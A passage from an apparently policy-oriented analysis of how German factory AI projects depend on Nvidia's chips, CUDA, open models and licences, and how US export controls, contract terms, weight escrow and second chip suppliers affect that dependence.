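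| Base model | Nvidia | Downloaded versions run, but no new ones arrive | Weeks for language, perhaps a year for world models |
| Adapted weights | Whoever the grant or contract names | They run | Retraining on a new base model, about €15,000 in computing for a simple case |
| Data | The factories | Unaffected if the factories keep copies | None |
| Data-centre operator | Telekom | Keeps operating unless Washington puts pressure on it | Weeks to months, if another site has room |

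**Chips.** Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, though outsiders can't fully check this. Chips already in Munich should therefore keep running, but some would fail each year. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, the chips or their memory caused about 220 of the 419 interruptions. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, Munich would still have about three quarters of its chips after three years without spares. The real losses would be smaller, because a restart or a repair fixes many faults.

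After Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, Russian companies kept training models with the chips they had, but they fell behind because they couldn't easily buy newer ones. If Germany were cut off, it would probably face the same slow decline.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, so AI chatbots don't strictly need Nvidia, although Bergt (2026) writes in *Was Nvidia so wichtig macht* that they would be inconceivable in their present form without Nvidia's chips. The most obvious alternative for a German buyer is AMD, which is also American. In a 2025 industry benchmark of low-rank adaptation, the method most factories would use, AMD reported that its MI325X was up to 8% faster than Nvidia's H200. Both chips are older than the Blackwell chips in Munich.

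**CUDA** is harder to replace than this result suggests. Programmers use it to write kernels, small programs that a GPU runs thousands of times in parallel. It also comes with libraries of ready-made kernels for tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing data between chips, which Nvidia has been extending since 2007.

Most AI developers use PyTorch, an open framework that calls the right library for the chip, and never write kernels themselves. Nearly the same PyTorch code runs on ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA, so moving a standard model to AMD chips may take a few days. Specialised parts take much longer. For Nemotron, engineers would have to check the kernels for its Mamba layers and convert any weights stored in Nvidia's own 4-bit format. Robot simulation is harder still to move, because Nvidia's Isaac Sim runs only on its RTX chips. A project could switch to an open simulator such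 as MuJoCo, but would have to rebuild its factory scenes.

Porting the code to new chips would cost €240,000 if it took four engineers six months at the salaries assumed earlier. If the new chips ran the code 20% slower at the same hourly price, each training run would cost 25% more. These costs are affordable for a research institute but not for a gearbox maker with one AI engineer.

Losing security fixes could hurt the Munich site sooner than losing speed. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's software for containers, which keep programs on a shared machine separate. An attacker could have used the flaw to break out of a container and take over the machine. Nvidia fixed it, but without such fixes Telekom might have to stop letting competing companies share servers. A factory running a model on its own disconnected computer could carry on.

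**The base model** is the easiest layer to protect because an institute only needs to keep a copy. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM-2, and withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a safety test. Users had already downloaded it under a permissive licence, and copies still circulate. A German institute that stores Nemotron and Cosmos today can likewise keep running them whatever Nvidia does next.

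It would miss the later versions, though. A project could replace its language model with another open one, such as Soofi S. Cosmos has fewer substitutes, and a German team that wanted to train its own world model would first need to collect a huge amount of suitable video.

A low-rank adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so a factory that leaves Nemotron has to train a new one. The factory can still reuse its cleaned repair records and held-out test, which cost more to make than the training run. Keeping both on its own premises therefore secures the most expensive part of the project.

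Having Telekom as the operator protects customers from an American cloud provider's decisions, but not completely from American law. In November 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, Telekom cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, in Hamburg. At the time, the Telekom group made about half its turnover in the United States. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled that an EU law against obeying such sanctions could make a cancellation void, but that courts must also weigh the losses the company would face.

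The United States is unlikely to sanction a manufacturer such as a hinge factory, but it could put pressure on Telekom, which now earns well over half its revenue there. The German state, which directly and indirectly owns more than a quarter of the company, can't remove that exposure. An operator without American business, such as a public computing centre, would be harder to pressure.

### Nvidia's licences

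A factory's right to keep using its copy of an open model depends on the model's licence, and Nvidia has changed its licence terms between releases. The 2025 version of the Nvidia Open Model License covered that year's Cosmos models and, initially, Nemotron 3 Nano. It lets users use the models commercially free of charge, modify them, and distribute the modified versions. Users own those versions, subject to Nvidia's rights in the original models, and Nvidia claims no rights in the outputs.

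The licence is described as perpetual, but a user automatically loses the rights it grants by removing a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one, or by suing anyone over a claim that the model infringes a copyright or patent. The lawsuit condition could matter to a publisher that uses the model, but is unlikely to matter to a press shop.

A third clause, more troublesome for a government, lets Nvidia update the licence to comply with laws and regulations. Users must then accept the new text or stop using the model and everything they have built from it. If the US government restricted open models, Nvidia could pass the restriction on to German users through this clause. Nvidia couldn't delete their copies, but a company with a legal department and an American subsidiary would probably stop using them.

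With Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026, Nvidia moved to a separate Nemotron licence that omits the guardrail clause. A project should therefore follow the licence that comes with the exact release it downloads, and store a copy with the weights. A robot project could well use both Nemotron and Cosmos, which may have different conditions.

CUDA has a stricter licence than the models. Users may not reverse-engineer the programs it produces to run them on another company's chips. They may still translate their own source code, so the restriction has little effect on a project that keeps its source code well organised. EU law also permits some decompiling to make programs work together, even if a contract forbids it, but nobody has tested how far this applies to CUDA.

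### Export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now in effect licenses such models, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie cites the shutdown, the dispute over Greenland and the throttling of the satellite service Starlink for Ukraine as reasons to reduce dependence.

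The episode applies fully to closed models that a factory rents. The effect of losing a model for 19 days would depend on its use. If the hinge supplier rented its fault-finding model, it would face about 25 stoppages without advice and lose roughly €1,500 in savings. A packing robot that needed a remote model would stand still for all 19 days, and the factory would need people to do the packing.

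Downloaded weights are much safer from American export controls, which generally don't apply to published software and technology, including open weights. A January 2025 rule restricted the export of the most powerful closed models' weights for the first time but did not cover open ones. The US government could still persuade or order Nvidia not to publish its next model, which would leave a German project stuck with an ageing one.

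The US government cannot switch off installed chips as Anthropic switched off its models, but American rules still apply to a chip after its sale, even one made in Taiwan. They can restrict who may buy it second-hand, who may repair it and what it may be used for. If the Commerce Department put a German operator on its Entity List of restricted companies, suppliers would need a licence to send it spare parts or updates.

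US controls on chip exports have usually treated Germany as a close partner. The January 2025 rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but it exempted most exports to 18 countries, including Germany. Because 17 of the 27 EU members were not on that list, a shared European project could have needed licences even if its German partners did not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

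The US government can also restrict exports without publishing a rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20, a chip designed to comply with the limits on China, now needed a licence, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. The following month it wrote to makers of chip-design software, including a Siemens subsidiary, which then restricted Chinese customers' access. The government lifted the restriction after about five weeks.

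A complete US ban on chip exports to Germany looks unlikely, because Nvidia would lose a market and President Trump ordered a programme in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI to allies. The United States could more plausibly attach conditions, such as requiring Germany to change a digital law before the next delivery. Germany has some leverage, because the machines that print Nvidia's chips contain mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. Withholding these parts would also hurt those two companies, however, and the finished machines come from ASML, which the Dutch government regulates.

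### Safeguards in contracts

A contract with Nvidia cannot override US government decisions, and a well-drafted one would almost certainly excuse Nvidia from any delivery that export rules forbid. Contract terms can protect Germany if Nvidia changes its strategy or prices. For protection against US restrictions, Germany has to rely on what it already has in the country, such as copies of software, spare parts and people who know how to use them.

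Good evidence supports **portable code**. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on Nvidia chips and once on AMD chips in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. The two versions performed almost identically. In 2025 the American company Zyphra trained ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, entirely on AMD hardware.

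Moving AI training to another company's chips can also fail. In late 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis found AMD's software too buggy to train models without extensive help, though the software has since improved. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei itself had by then trained a 718-billion-parameter model on 6,000 of its own chips. It used 30% of their nominal speed, close to the 35% that DeepSeek's figures imply for Nvidia's chips.

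A clause that only asks for "portable code" is therefore worth little, and the ministries should make part of the grant depend on a demonstration. A grant recipient could repeat a tenth of its post-training on another make of chip and show that the resulting model scores within two points of the original. In the simple case, the computing would cost about €1,500.

With **weights in escrow**, a neutral party holds a copy of the weights and releases it under agreed conditions, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. Software buyers have used such arrangements for decades. Published weights can simply be downloaded, so escrow is useful for what the partners don't publish, including cleaned training data, training code and unreleased versions. Deposits tend to be incomplete, so the holder should test them once a year by rebuilding the model from the files. Nvidia is unlikely to deposit its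 private training data, but it may agree to an irrevocable licence for a named version, without the update clause.

**Public ownership** would stop a grant recipient from selling the models to a foreign company and closing them. An open licence already achieves much of this. The Finnish company Silo AI and the University of Turku trained the Poro language model on the LUMI supercomputer and released it under an open licence. AMD bought Silo AI in 2024, but anyone can still use Poro.

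Neither arrangement keeps a model up to date. An international group trained BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer in 2022. It is still available, but much smaller models outperformed it within a year, and few people use it now. If the state wants to own the results, it also has to pay a team to maintain them. Hintze lists ownership among the questions the declaration left open, so the ministries can still settle it in the first grant agreements.

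Using a second chip supplier works even at the largest scale. Anthropic trains its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, which gives it more capacity and a stronger position when negotiating prices. Germany relies more heavily on Nvidia for its public computing. According to Nvidia, the new Blue Lion supercomputer near Munich was designed around its chips, as was JUPITER in Jülich. The Hunter system in Stuttgart uses AMD chips, so German projects can already try another supplier's chips without building a new system.

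If the ministries spent €40 million on computing and reserved €6 million of it for non-Nvidia chips that were 20% slower, they would lose about €1.2 million worth of computing, or 3% of the total. That is a reasonable price for having engineers who have worked with both Nvidia's chips and the alternatives.

Buying chips from AMD, Google or Amazon would make Germany less dependent on Nvidia but not on the United States, since all three companies are American. Huawei isn't a realistic alternative, because Germany is removing its equipment from mobile networks on security grounds, and the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. European companies such as Axelera AI in the Netherlands make chips for running finished models, and Glauner points to German makers of chips built directly into machines. None of these European companies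 yet offers a replacement for Nvidia's chips in training large models.

For now, Europe can reduce its dependence on the United States faster in factories than in data centres. A fault-finding model the size of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning needs only one modest computer beside a factory press. The factory could keep a second computer as a spare and run its full test of the model once a year with the network disconnected.
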